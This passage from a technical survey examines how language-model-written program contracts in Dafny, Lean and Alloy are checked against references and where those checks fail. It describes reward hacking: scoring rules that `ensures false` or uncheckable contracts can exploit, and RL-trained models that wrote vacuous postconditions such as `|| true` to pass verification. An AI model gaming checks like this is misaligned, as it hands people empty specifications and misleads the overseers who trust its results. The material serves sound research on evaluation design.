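For the incorrect programs, the models received the requirement and the code without being told that the code was wrong. A faithful contract should fail verification against such code. The three models produced 1,730 contracts with valid syntax, and 185 of them verified against the buggy code. Wang and colleagues used test cases to class 74 of these as weak and 111 as misled, meaning that the contract specified the buggy behaviour. This classification is approximate and agreed only moderately with human judgement.

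A completeness check against a trusted reference exposes a contract that requires the bug's output, because that contract forbids the right output. The same contract passes if the check uses the buggy program as the reference. A contract that is only too weak still allows the right output, so only a soundness check exposes it.

Repeated repair did not always help. Wang and colleagues built a procedure in which the model first writes a contract from the requirement alone, then revises it using feedback from Frama-C and a language model judge. The revision rounds raised GPT-5.5's successes on correct programs from 110 to 166, but slightly lowered its successes on incorrect programs, where success meant a faithful contract, from 256 to 251. The other two models improved on both kinds of program.

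### Checking code and contract against each other

Proving a program against a contract tests only one direction. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, add the other, so that they can score a contract and its code without any reference specification. First, Dafny proves that the code meets the contract. Then it checks a second, automatically constructed method, which for IndexOfMax would look like this:

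```
method CheckIndexOfMax(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  var i: int := *;                       // any integer
  assume 0 <= i < a.Length;
  assume forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i];
  var j := IndexOfMax(a);
  assert i == j;
}
```

The method takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the contract and asserts that this output equals the code's. Since Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's contract, the assertion in effect requires the contract to allow just one output for each input. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a method returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For the inputs 3 and 5, both 4 and 5 satisfy that postcondition, so the assertion fails.

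It also fails for the reference contract of IndexOfMax, because on [3,7,7] `i` may be 1 while `j` is 2. No program can be equivalent to that contract in this sense.

Zeng and colleagues report that, in older Dafny benchmarks, 76% of examples passed both directions for DafnySynthesis, 61% for CloverBench and 43% for DafnyBench. They take the failures as a sign of poor specifications, and some clearly are. For instance, one contract for a method that changes an array does not require the array's length to stay the same. But a contract that deliberately leaves a choice open would also fail, so the scores do not show how many contracts are faulty.

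A second weakness appears when the same model writes both the code and the contract. A program that always returns 0, paired with `ensures i == 0`, passes in both directions. So does any program paired with `requires false`, because the second method also assumes the precondition. On a set of newly composed problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, at 2.65%, but Zeng and colleagues found that many of these pairs used simplified code that did not do what the problem asked.

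They therefore add a second step, in which one language model translates the contract back into English and another compares the result with the original request. This step can catch a trivial pair, but unlike the first step, it relies on a model's judgement rather than proof. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 contracts that their tests had shown to be wrong.

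## Specifications that no program can satisfy

Contract C rejects some correct programs. A sound contract can even reject every program. We call a contract implementable if every input that satisfies P_gen has at least one output that satisfies Q_gen. A single input with no such output makes the contract unimplementable, because a program must return an acceptable output for every input that satisfies P_gen.

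Contract D has no acceptable output for any input:

```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)   // contract D
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] < a[i]
```

The last line seems intended to require that `a[i]` be larger than every other element. But `k` also takes the value `i`, so the line requires `a[i] < a[i]`, which is never true. Excluding that case with `k != i` would only partly fix the specification. The array [3,1] would then have an answer, but [3,7,7] still would not, because neither 7 is larger than the other.

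Contract E fails on just one input:

```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)   // contract E
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
```

E is the reference without its precondition, so it requires a valid index into the empty array, which has none. Even a program that handles every other array correctly does not satisfy E.

### Both contracts pass soundness

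D has the same precondition as the reference, so (1) holds. `a[k] < a[i]` implies `a[k] <= a[i]`, so (3) holds too. E admits every array, so (1) holds, and it has the same postcondition as the reference, so (3) holds.

The extreme case is a contract with no precondition and the postcondition `ensures false`. It admits every input, so (1) holds, and false implies any postcondition, so (3) holds. Neither step depends on the reference, so this contract is sound against every reference. Similarly, the contract with `requires false` and `ensures true` is complete against every reference.

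An unimplementable contract is sound against any reference, because the set of programs that meet it is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. A model rewarded for soundness alone could therefore earn the full reward by submitting `ensures false` every time. A contract that is unimplementable by mistake, like D, would also earn the full reward.

### What completeness adds

Implication (4) fails for D, because on [3,7,7] the reference allows the output 1 and D forbids it. Implication (2) does not detect the problem, because the preconditions are the same. For E, (4) holds because the postconditions are the same, but (2) fails because E admits the empty array and the reference does not.

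If the reference is implementable, any generated contract that satisfies (2) and (4) is implementable too. By (2), the reference admits every input that the generated contract admits. For each such input, some output satisfies Q_ref because the reference is implementable, and that output also satisfies Q_gen by (4).

The argument fails without that proviso. If E were made the reference by mistake, no output would satisfy Q_ref on the empty array. Implication (4) would then hold vacuously there, and a model that submitted E would pass all four implications. The correct contract, with its precondition, would fail (1), because the faulty reference requires programs to handle the empty array.

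A specification can also be impossible to satisfy because no program can compute the required outputs, even though they exist. The Queen's University lecture notes *Unimplementable Specifications* (2021) give the standard example, a function HALTS that returns true if a given function terminates on a given argument and false otherwise. A contract for HALTS counts as implementable under the definition above because every input has a correct answer, but no program can compute that answer for every input. If a generated contract is complete and some program meets the reference, that program also meets the generated contract, so the contract can be satisfied.

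### Miracles

The problem is as old as the theory of refinement. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the weakest precondition wp(S, R) as the condition on the starting state that is just sufficient for the program S to terminate with R true. The first property he lists is

wp(S, F) = F

where F is the condition that no state satisfies. In words, there is no starting state from which a program is guaranteed to finish with a false statement true. Dijkstra called this the Law of the Excluded Miracle. One of the paper's example programs finds the place of a maximum among n values, with n > 0, and may return any of the tied places. Its specification is almost exactly the reference for IndexOfMax, including the condition that E leaves out.

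The law holds for programs but fails once specifications also count as programs, as they do in the refinement calculus of Morgan and colleagues. In that calculus, [true, false] is a legitimate specification. It requires termination from every starting state in a final state that satisfies false, which is impossible. This specification, which they call a miracle, refines every specification, but no executable program refines it. They kept miracles because they simplify the calculus, just as allowing negative numbers simplifies arithmetic by giving "3 from 2" an answer. Ralph-Johan Back's version of the calculus did not include miracles.

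The textbook that followed, Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* (1990), calls the two extremes "magic", written [true, false], and "abort", written [false, true]. Magic refines everything, and everything refines abort. Magic corresponds to `ensures false`, and abort corresponds to the empty contract that passes every completeness check.

Morgan calls a specification feasible if its precondition implies that some final state satisfies the postcondition, which is the definition of implementability used here. Morgan's example of an infeasible specification has the same fault as E. It starts from a specification that sets y to a square root of x, for x in a limited range. The first step requires the root to be non-negative, and the second extends the range to every non-negative x. Both steps improve the specification for the customer. The third step extends the range to every real x, which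 the laws of refinement also allow, but then no y satisfies the postcondition when x is negative.

Yet the method does not check feasibility at every step. Morgan explains that infeasible specifications cannot lead to incorrect code, because they lead to no code at all: "They lose time, but not human life." This is a good defence when the work ends with a program, since someone who tried to derive a program from E would get stuck at the empty array and go back. It does not apply to a score based only on comparing two contracts, because the model receives that score before anyone has tried to write the code.

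### Checking that an output exists

Three remedies avoid the need for completeness, and all of them leave contract C alone if applied with care.

A verification gate requires a proof that a given program meets the generated contract before any other check counts. A terminating program that meets a contract produces an acceptable output for every input the contract admits, so D, E and `ensures false` can never pass. But the gate also rejects implementable contracts that the given program does not meet, such as contract C when the program is Marché's.

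A witness program is less restrictive, because any program that meets the contract will do, including one that the model writes for the purpose. The left-to-right scan is a witness for C, whichever program the task came with. Dijkstra pointed out this use of a program after deriving code for the larger of two numbers, when he remarked in passing that the derivation had also proved that two numbers always have a maximum. A witness can be slow and clumsy, but someone still has to prove that it meets the contract.

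The third remedy dispenses with the program and proves the definition directly:

∀x. P_gen(x) ⇒ ∃y. Q_gen(x, y)

Refuting this can be very easy, as with E, where the empty array is a counterexample. Proving it takes more work. For the reference contract, one has to show that every non-empty array has a largest element. The natural proof is by induction on the length, keeping the largest element so far and comparing it with the next. These are the same steps as the left-to-right scan, so for this task the direct check saves little effort over a witness.

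As a shortcut, an automatic solver can search for one input and one output that satisfy P_gen and Q_gen together, but this only tests whether some input has a valid output, not whether every input does. The check detects D, which has no such pair, but misses E, because the array [5] with output 0 satisfies E.

| Check | Contract C | Contract D | Contract E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | accepts | accepts | accepts |
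| Completeness | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Verification gate with Marché's program | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Verification gate with the left-to-right scan | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Witness program | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Proof that every admitted input has an output | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| One satisfying input and output | accepts | rejects | accepts |

These remedies have to accompany soundness, because the weak contract A passes all of them.

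### Why termination matters

The gate and the witness work only if the proof covers termination. Partial correctness doesn't require termination, so an endless loop satisfies every contract, even `ensures false`. The Viper Project's manual for Gobra, a verifier for Go, demonstrates this with a function, `infiniteZero`, that loops forever and has the postcondition `false`. Gobra checks partial correctness by default, so a gate that uses the default settings would accept `ensures false`.

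Requiring termination was also Dijkstra's main change to Hoare's approach. Without that requirement, an endless loop would have been a counterexample to the Law of the Excluded Miracle.

For Dafny's termination proofs, as Dafny's *Termination* explains, each loop or recursive call needs a measure, a value that gets strictly smaller every time and cannot decrease forever. For the left-to-right scan, the number of elements still to be examined will do. The mark that switches the proof off is `decreases *`, and with it the following passes:

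```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)
  ensures false
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

After a loop, the verifier may assume that the loop's condition is false. Here the condition is `true`, so the verifier may assume that `true` is false, and the postcondition follows. The reasoning is valid because execution never reaches that point. A gate that uses Dafny must therefore reject `decreases *`. This is simple to enforce because, according to Dafny's *Specifications*, a method that contains a possibly endless loop, or calls a method that may not terminate, must itself be marked `decreases *`.

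### Comparing whole programs

Requiring equivalence should exclude impossible contracts, but it depends on how the theorem is stated. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval, ask a model to write a specification and then prove it equivalent to a reference written by a person. A specification in CLEVER is a statement about a program f and an input x. If we write Ref(f, x) for the reference and Gen(f, x) for the model's version, the theorem to prove is

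∀f. (∀x. Ref(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Gen(f, x))

It means that the programs that meet the reference on all inputs are exactly those that meet the generated specification on all inputs.

Suppose the reference specification has an impossible input u, so Ref(f, u) is false for every f. Then "for all x, Ref(f, x)" is also false for every f. If the generated specification has an impossible input too, even a different one, the right-hand side of the equivalence is false for every f. Two false statements are equivalent, so the theorem holds whatever the specifications require on other inputs.

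Contract D accepts any output on the empty array and rejects every output on all other arrays. Contract E rejects every output on the empty array and accepts only the correct outputs on all other arrays. The two contracts disagree on every input, yet a theorem of CLEVER's form would make them equivalent, because no program satisfies either. The four implications distinguish them because they compare outputs input by input. With E as the reference, (1) fails on the empty array and (4) fails on [3,7,7].

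If the reference is implementable, the theorem has no such gap, since some program meets the reference and must then meet the generated specification too. But if the reference has even one impossible input, no program can meet it, and the theorem is true only for generated specifications that no program can meet either. A correct specification can therefore never pass, even though `false` always can.

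In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER with three AI systems and found two proofs of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 produced both in a run where it was asked to write several alternative specifications for each task.

- **Entry 67** takes a string such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and needs the two numbers in it. The reference says that suitable numbers exist in the string but has no precondition to exclude malformed strings, so a string without them has no acceptable output. In other runs, Claude had reported this reference as faulty.
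- **Entry 160** evaluates an arithmetic expression. The benchmark supplies a helper function that returns "none" on division by zero, and the rest of the entry makes no provision for that result. An expression that divides by zero therefore has no acceptable answer.

Lean correctly accepted both proofs, because the theorems are true. A vacuous proof earns credit only for the specification, so the effect on CLEVER's overall score is limited. A model must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference, which is impossible when no program can satisfy the reference.

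Sosso and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to state the equivalence separately for each input:

∀f. ∀x. Ref(f, x) ↔ Gen(f, x)

An impossible input then no longer affects the comparison on other inputs, so D and E would fail. But two specifications that are impossible to satisfy on the same input and agree on all others would still pass, just as E passes all four implications against itself.

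This form can also be too strict, because a CLEVER-style specification may mention the program's results on other inputs. Thakur and colleagues give such a specification for the Fibonacci numbers, as an example of a style that reveals the implementation. It requires the result at n to be the sum of the program's own results at n−1 and n−2. A program that returns 5 at 0, 5 at 1 and 10 at 2 satisfies this at 2, although the correct value there is 1. An input-by-input comparison with an ordinary definition of the Fibonacci numbers would therefore report a difference at 2. Comparing whole programs correctly shows that the two specifications are equivalent, because only the Fibonacci function meets either one on all inputs.

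The other repair, which handles both problems, is to require a witness program that provably meets each specification. Once someone has proved CLEVER's theorem, one witness is enough, because any program that meets one specification also meets the other.

### Writing "and" for "implies"

Impossible references often come from a small slip. Unlike a Dafny contract, a CLEVER specification is a single logical statement, so its author has to join the precondition and the postcondition by hand. The right way is "if the input is valid, the output is correct":

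P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

On an invalid input this demands nothing. It is easy to write instead

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y)

which says that the input is valid and the output is correct. On an invalid input this is false whatever the program returns, because a program cannot make its input valid after the fact. For IndexOfMax, the second version requires the array to be non-empty as part of the result. It is contract E with one more clause.

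Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's reference specifications faulty. They classed 15 of these as impossible for any program to satisfy, the largest group among the mistakes in writing Lean. Entry 49, which concerns a remainder modulo p, includes p > 0 in the requirement, so no output is acceptable when p = 0. Entry 50 makes the same mistake with the condition that a string be alphabetic, and entry 152 with the condition that two lists have equal length.

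Some of the 15 are too weak rather than impossible. Entry 84 should require that the output contain only binary digits "and" meet a further requirement. Instead, the binary-digit check is the condition of an "if", so an output that fails the check doesn't have to meet the further requirement. The task in entry 72 is to decide whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. Its reference specifies what must hold if the answer is true and when the answer must be false, but not when the answer must be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it.

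Proving that some program satisfies each reference specification would have exposed the impossible ones before anyone used the benchmark. CLEVER has Lean programs for 43 of its 161 entries, and complete correctness proofs for four. Such a proof does not expose a weak reference, however. Entry 72 has a weak reference and is one of the four.

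## How the implications are proved, refuted or left undecided

Each of the four implications is a claim about every array, so nobody can check it case by case. A proof covers all the cases at once, while a single counterexample refutes the claim. If neither is found before the time runs out, the implication remains undecided.

Failing to find a proof does not by itself refute a claim, because the search can also fail when the claim is true. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* formalizes this by treating a language model that writes proofs as a random process. If a claim is true, the model finds a proof with some probability p, which depends on the claim and the model. If the claim is false, the probability is zero, because the proof checker rejects every bad proof.

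The study's reference specifications show how large this effect can be. Experts wrote and cross-reviewed one for each of 164 HumanEval problems. Six models then tried to prove that each reference accepts all the known correct input-output pairs for its problem. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on the first pair for 124 problems but on every pair for only 50. The experts are unlikely to have got the other 114 references wrong.

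### Automatic solvers

Dafny can check an implication written as a lemma, a statement whose `requires` lines are the assumptions and whose `ensures` lines are the conclusion. This lemma states implication (3) for contract C, the one that demands the first index of the largest value:

```
lemma PostconditionSound(a: array<int>, i: int)
  requires a.Length > 0                                    // P_ref
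  requires 0 <= i < a.Length                               // Q_gen
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] < a[i]
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length                                // Q_ref
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
{ }
```

Dafny turns the lemma into formulas for the automatic solver Z3. The braces, where a proof would go, are empty because the conclusion only repeats two of the assumptions.

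Implication (4) swaps the two postconditions. It is false, since [3,7,7] with output 2 is a counterexample, and Dafny reports that it could not prove the conclusion. But the same error appears when an implication is true and the solver needs a hint, such as an induction. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports that a failed solver run typically yields only a generic counterexample or a timeout. A suggested counterexample is worth testing, because evaluating both contracts on its values shows whether they really disagree.

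*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses lemmas of this kind to compare Dafny programs written by language models with reference programs. One lemma checks P_ref ⇔ P_gen and another checks Q_ref ⇔ Q_gen, with a 30-second limit per verifier call. As stated, the second check has no guard, so it is stricter than (3) and (4) together. Suppose a contract for IndexOfMax keeps the reference's precondition but words its postcondition as "if the array is not empty, `i` is the index of a largest element". The same programs meet both contracts, but the check fails because the new postcondition is true on the empty array and the reference's is false.

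### Proofs written in Lean

Lean can handle longer proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so a language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model. Lean also displays what remains to be proved after each step, which gives the model something specific to work on when an attempt fails. To refute an implication, the model proves its negation, usually by giving a counterexample and showing that it violates the implication.

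*SeQLean* (2026) applies this to database queries, checking whether two queries always return the same result. If an automatic procedure can't settle the question, a language model decides whether the queries are equivalent and writes a proof or a counterexample, which counts only if Lean accepts it. On two collections of query pairs, the model added three proofs and seven counterexamples to what the automatic procedure had found.

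Proof searches often fail even when two statements probably mean the same thing. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate textbook mathematics into Lean, then searched for proofs that two translations of the same sentence implied each other. In each of the 183 pairs, an expert had confirmed one translation and two language-model judges had accepted the other. The search proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided. It succeeded on all 46 pairs whose wording matched after simple normalisation, but on only 67 of the 137 whose wording differed. A reference comparison that relied on this search would therefore favour contracts phrased like the reference.

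### Bounded search in Alloy

Alloy, a specification language, avoids undecided results by checking only a limited range of cases. The user limits the number of objects, and an automatic solver covers every case within that limit. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*, used Alloy to grade formulas written by language models for 11 properties of graphs and relations, such as "no element is related to itself". Alloy searched for a case with at most three objects of each kind, its default limit, in which the model's formula and the reference disagreed. If it found none, they scored the formula as correct.

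As Wu and Sullivan (2026), in *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs*, point out, finding no disagreement is evidence only within the bounds. Suppose a contract for IndexOfMax replaces the reference's last line with this:

```
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && k < 3 ==> a[k] <= a[i]
```

The contract compares `a[i]` with the first three elements only. A search over arrays of up to three elements finds no difference from the reference. But on [1,1,1,2], the contract allows the output 0, which the reference does not.

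Few people would write that contract by accident, and many ordinary mistakes show up in very small cases. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, give an example from their own students. The requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses, and the most common wrong formula says that no professor is enrolled. This formula passes two sensible tests written by GPT-5, one with an enrolled student and one with an enrolled professor who is not a student. Alloy can expose the error with just one person and one course, because the formula wrongly bars someone who is both a professor and a student from enrolling and wrongly allows someone who is neither.

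### VERINA's evaluator, step by step

For each implication, the evaluator that Ye and colleagues built for VERINA works as follows:

1. Language models try to write a Lean proof of the implication. If Lean accepts one, the implication holds.
2. Otherwise, the evaluator substitutes inputs and outputs from the task's test suite, which typically has about five positive tests and twelve negative ones. Lean works out whether the implication holds in each case, if it can do so by calculation.
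3. Some contracts still contain a "for every" or "there exists" after the substitution. For these, a tool called Plausible tries up to 1,000 generated values.
4. The evaluator repeats the process for the negated claim. If one run is definite and the other is not, it keeps the definite result.

The fourth step helps because testing random values can refute a "for every" claim but not a "there exists" claim. Negating a "there exists" claim turns it into a "for every" claim, and a counterexample to the negation confirms the original.

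An implication that passes the tests but is not proved gets the verdict "might hold". If the tools cannot evaluate it at all, the verdict is "unknown". In one such case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition about a list's longest increasing subsequence, and the postcondition began "for every list of integers `s`". There are infinitely many such lists, and testing random ones gave no usable answer.

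The reference for removing the element at position k from an array s requires k < s.size. On a five-element array, the positive test with k = 4 refutes (1) for the faulty precondition k < s.size − 1, and the negative test with k = 5 refutes (2) for the faulty precondition k < s.size + 1. If the only positive test had k = 2, the precondition k < s.size − 1 would pass, and the evaluator would report that (1) might hold.

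### Which test can refute which implication

An implication fails only where its left side is true and its right side is false. In (1), P_ref is on the left, so a counterexample must be an input that the reference admits. In (2), P_ref is on the right, so a counterexample must be an input that the reference excludes. Implications (3) and (4) both assume P_ref, so a counterexample to either needs an input that the reference admits. The reference must forbid the output in a counterexample to (3) and allow it in a counterexample to (4).

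| Implication | Test that can refute it | Result that refutes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | valid input | the generated precondition rejects it | contract B on [5] |
| (2) | invalid input | the generated precondition admits it | contract E on the empty array |
| (3) | valid input, wrong output | the generated postcondition allows it | contract A on [3,7,7] with output 0 |
| (4) | valid input, right output | the generated postcondition forbids it | contract C on [3,7,7] with output 2 |

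A suite of only correct examples can therefore refute (1) and (4) but never (2) or (3). When a task has several right answers, the result also depends on which ones the suite includes. For example, if the only output listed for [3,7,7] is 1, contract C passes. Ye and colleagues make negative tests by altering positive ones and confirm that the reference rejects each, so another right answer cannot be included as a wrong one.

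A single oversight can refute both implications. One task is to find the smallest single-digit prime factor of n, and the reference requires the answer 0 when n is 0. A postcondition generated by o4-mini omitted that case. It rejected the correct output, 0, which refutes (4), and accepted 2, which refutes (3).

### Scores with a range

In 2025, Ye and colleagues had to rely mostly on the tests, because o4-mini proved only 3.7% of its own contracts sound and complete, while 51.0% passed the tests. Every proved contract also passed the tests. Ye and colleagues examined 20 contracts that had passed without a proof and judged the tests right about all of them. This result is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the tests were wrong 10% of the time.

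They report each score as a range. The lower bound counts every unknown as a failure, and the upper bound counts it as a pass. These are the results for implication (4), the completeness of the postcondition:

| Model | Passes | Fails | Unknown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.1% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 57.1–74.6% |
| o4-mini | 55.6% | 2.7% | 19.0% | 55.6–74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.0 | 50.1% | 1.4% | 21.3% | 50.1–71.4% |
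| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 48.2% | 1.6% | 19.6% | 48.2–67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 1.0% | 10.9% | 47.5–58.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 28.2–29.1% |

The remaining contracts did not compile. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same lower bound, but their upper bounds differ by more than nine points, so how they compare depends on how unknowns are counted. Ye and colleagues found that more capable models often write logically more complex postconditions, which the tools are less able to evaluate. Counting unknowns as failures therefore lowers those models' scores the most. Preconditions are simpler, and no model had more than 8.5% unknown verdicts on them.

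On the complete task, with all four implications required, o3 had the best score, 52.3%.

More random testing would not have helped much. For o4-mini's contracts, increasing the number of generated values from 10 to 1,000 removed about a third of the unknowns, but increasing it to 2,000 removed no more.

### What the provers of 2026 can settle

Provers have improved a lot since then. The clearest record is VERINA's proof task, in which the model must prove that the reference code satisfies the reference specification. In 2025, the best general-purpose model, o3, solved 4.9% of the tasks on its first attempt. Goedel Prover V2, which specialises in proofs, solved 11.2%, and the best result after 64 rounds of correction was 20.1%.

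By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) had settled all 189 tasks by proof or refutation. Its system, EasyProver, runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 that divide up the work. A month later, *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proved 188 of the tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download, at an average cost of about six cents per task. It refuted the remaining task, whose statement lacks a necessary precondition even though at least two people had reviewed the task by hand when VERINA was built.

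VeriContest has 1,007 programming contest problems, and the best model in its original tests proved 13.95% of them on the first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the problems into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all the theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem.

All of these proofs compare code with a contract. Comparing two contracts needs no loop invariants, so it should usually be easier, and the same provers could probably prove or refute most of the cases that VERINA labels "might hold".

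Stronger provers also make a failed proof more informative. Suppose that a share π of the implications under test are true and that the prover finds a proof for a share p of the true ones. After a failed attempt, the probability that the implication is true is

π(1 − p) / (1 − πp)

If half the implications are true and p, the chance of proving a true one, is 7% (roughly o4-mini's success rate on its own contracts that passed the tests), then an implication still has a 48% chance of being true after a proof attempt fails, so the failure is almost no evidence that it is false. If p is 95%, that chance is about 5%, and the implication is probably false.

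The calculation requires a realistic value of p for the contracts being checked, and p still varies widely. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues also built a harder collection, AEGIS, from Rust programs translated into Lean, with specifications written by a model. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 and left 943 open. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases, but 31.0% of those that gave an explicit contract.

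### What an unknown should earn in training

A benchmark can publish a range, but training a model requires a single score for each attempt. Suppose a contract scores 1 if the checker confirms it, 0 if the checker refutes it, and u if the verdict is unknown. If a plainly written contract for some task would score q on average, a contract too obscure for the checker to settle scores higher whenever q is below u. Counting unknowns as passes sets u to 1, and a model could then maximize its score by adding a "for every list" to every contract. Half credit still rewards obscurity on tasks that the model would usually get wrong.

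Setting u to 0 removes that incentive but favours contracts that are easy to prove, because a correct contract now gets no reward unless the prover succeeds. This can be harmless, or even useful, if the checker requires all four implications, because an easy contract must still be equivalent to the reference. But contracts written in a particular style may be the easiest to prove. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Gemini had much more trouble with the human-written references when the experts rewrote them, with the aim of describing the same behaviour, without recursive functions that the proof assistant can run.

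Setting u to 0 does not protect a soundness-only reward from `ensures false`, or a completeness-only reward from the empty contract, because the checker immediately confirms that each specification meets the one requirement it is tested on.

An evaluation can also treat unknown results differently in the two directions. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* fails a contract unless it is proved to accept every right output, but counts a wrong output against it only if the contract is proved to accept that output. An unknown therefore counts against completeness and in favour of soundness. With a weak prover, this rule rejects good contracts and lets weak ones pass.

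Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues propose AEGIS as a source of training rewards but have not yet trained a model on it. In their design, "An unresolved task gives no signal." They use random testing only to find counterexamples, so a statement that passes the tests gets no reward until it is proved. This is stricter than VERINA, where "might hold" counts as a pass.

However, leaving out unresolved attempts can still favor output that is hard to check. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same task, so an attempt with no signal has the same effect as an average one. That is better than a refutation, so a model gains from being hard to check when it is likely to be wrong. A longer search on the unresolved cases would reduce this gain but would take more computing time per contract.

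## Training models with a reward for one-way strength

Yan and colleagues turned one-way strength into a training reward. Their task starts from a finished Dafny program without its contracts and loop invariants, and the model must return the whole program with both filled in. (In early trials they asked only for the missing lines, but models struggled to say where each line belonged.)

A language model also wrote the references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated about 20,000 programs, most of them translated from Python. Dafny checked each program against its annotations, so the programs meet their references. People only spot-checked the results, so a reference may still specify too little.

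The models were five versions of Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each first learned Dafny by imitating a few thousand annotated programs, then went through reinforcement learning on 4,500 more. For every program the model wrote four versions, and training made the versions that scored above the group's average more likely. There were three rewards:

- **Syntax reward:** the annotated program compiles.
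- **Verification reward:** Dafny proves that the code meets the generated contract.
- **Subset reward:** the generated contract is at least as strong as the reference, which Dafny checks by proving (1) and (3).

Some runs used only the first two rewards, and others added the third. Yan and colleagues use the term "spec superiority rate" for the share of contracts that pass the subset check, although an exact copy of the reference also passes.

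### Easy contracts under the verification reward

These are the results on 512 programs held back from training, with one attempt per program:

| Model size | Verified: imitation only | Verified: verification reward | Verified: subset reward added | As strong as the reference: imitation only | As strong: verification reward | As strong: subset reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 18.0% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
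| 1.5B | 41.6% | 86.0% | 72.4% | 22.1% | 27.0% | 40.4% |
| 3B | 48.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 7B | 53.3% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 49.8% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 92.6% | 85.9% | 34.2% | 37.3% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward, the smallest model's pass rate nearly tripled, but the share of its contracts that were at least as strong as the reference barely changed. Yan and colleagues report that this share kept falling during training. However, at every model size, the share in the table is slightly higher than it was before reinforcement learning, so presumably it rose at first or the table uses an earlier checkpoint.

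Assuming every contract counted as strong enough also verified, the share of verified contracts that were strong enough fell from 54% before reinforcement learning to 22% afterwards for the smallest model, and from 54% to 40% for the largest.

The models got there by leaving out clauses that Dafny could not prove and writing others that are true of any program. One method sets up a board with nine cells. Its generated postconditions include these:

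```
  ensures -1.111 == -1.111
  ensures 500 <= 5000
  ensures "abc" == "abc"
```

None of them mentions the board. Another method rewrites an arithmetic expression in a different notation and returns the result as a list called `rpn`. It received this clause:

```
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |rpn| ==> rpn[i].Number? || true
```

This appears to require every item in the list to be a number, but the `|| true` ("or true") at the end makes the condition always true. A filter that looked only for the text `ensures true` would miss it.

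A third contract, for a method that looks for the letter p in a square grid, is weak but not absurd. The reference requires the grid to contain a p and the returned position to hold one. The contract the model wrote under the verification reward requires only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the size of the grid, so a program that always returns (−1, −1) meets it.

### What the subset reward changed and cost

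Adding the subset reward raised the largest model's share of strong enough contracts from 37.3% to 55.3%, but its pass rate fell from 92.6% to 85.9%. The smallest model's pass rate fell much more, and its share of strong enough contracts rose less. Some of the drop in pass rates probably doesn't matter, since the earlier passes included contracts that constrained nothing.

The improvement also carried over to 300 harder programs that chain several functions together. The 14B model verified 14.0% of them after training with all three rewards, compared with 8.3% after imitation alone. The share of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

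Empty contracts became rare after this training. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of the trained 3B model and classed 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and only 4 as trivial. Some of the 60 may not be weak, because the group includes cases where the comparison failed to parse.

One of the supposedly weak contracts was arguably better than its reference. The program handles weather readings, and Claude's reference requires every reading, even humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The trained model's contract instead requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero. This precondition is more sensible, but it fails (1) because the reference allows a humidity of −5, so it earned no subset reward.

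As printed, the contract written for the grid search under the subset reward fails (3), although Yan and colleagues present it as strictly stronger than the reference. It has two postconditions. If both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no p. If neither coordinate is −1, the position holds a p. The output (−1, 5) falls under neither case, so the contract allows it, but the reference does not.

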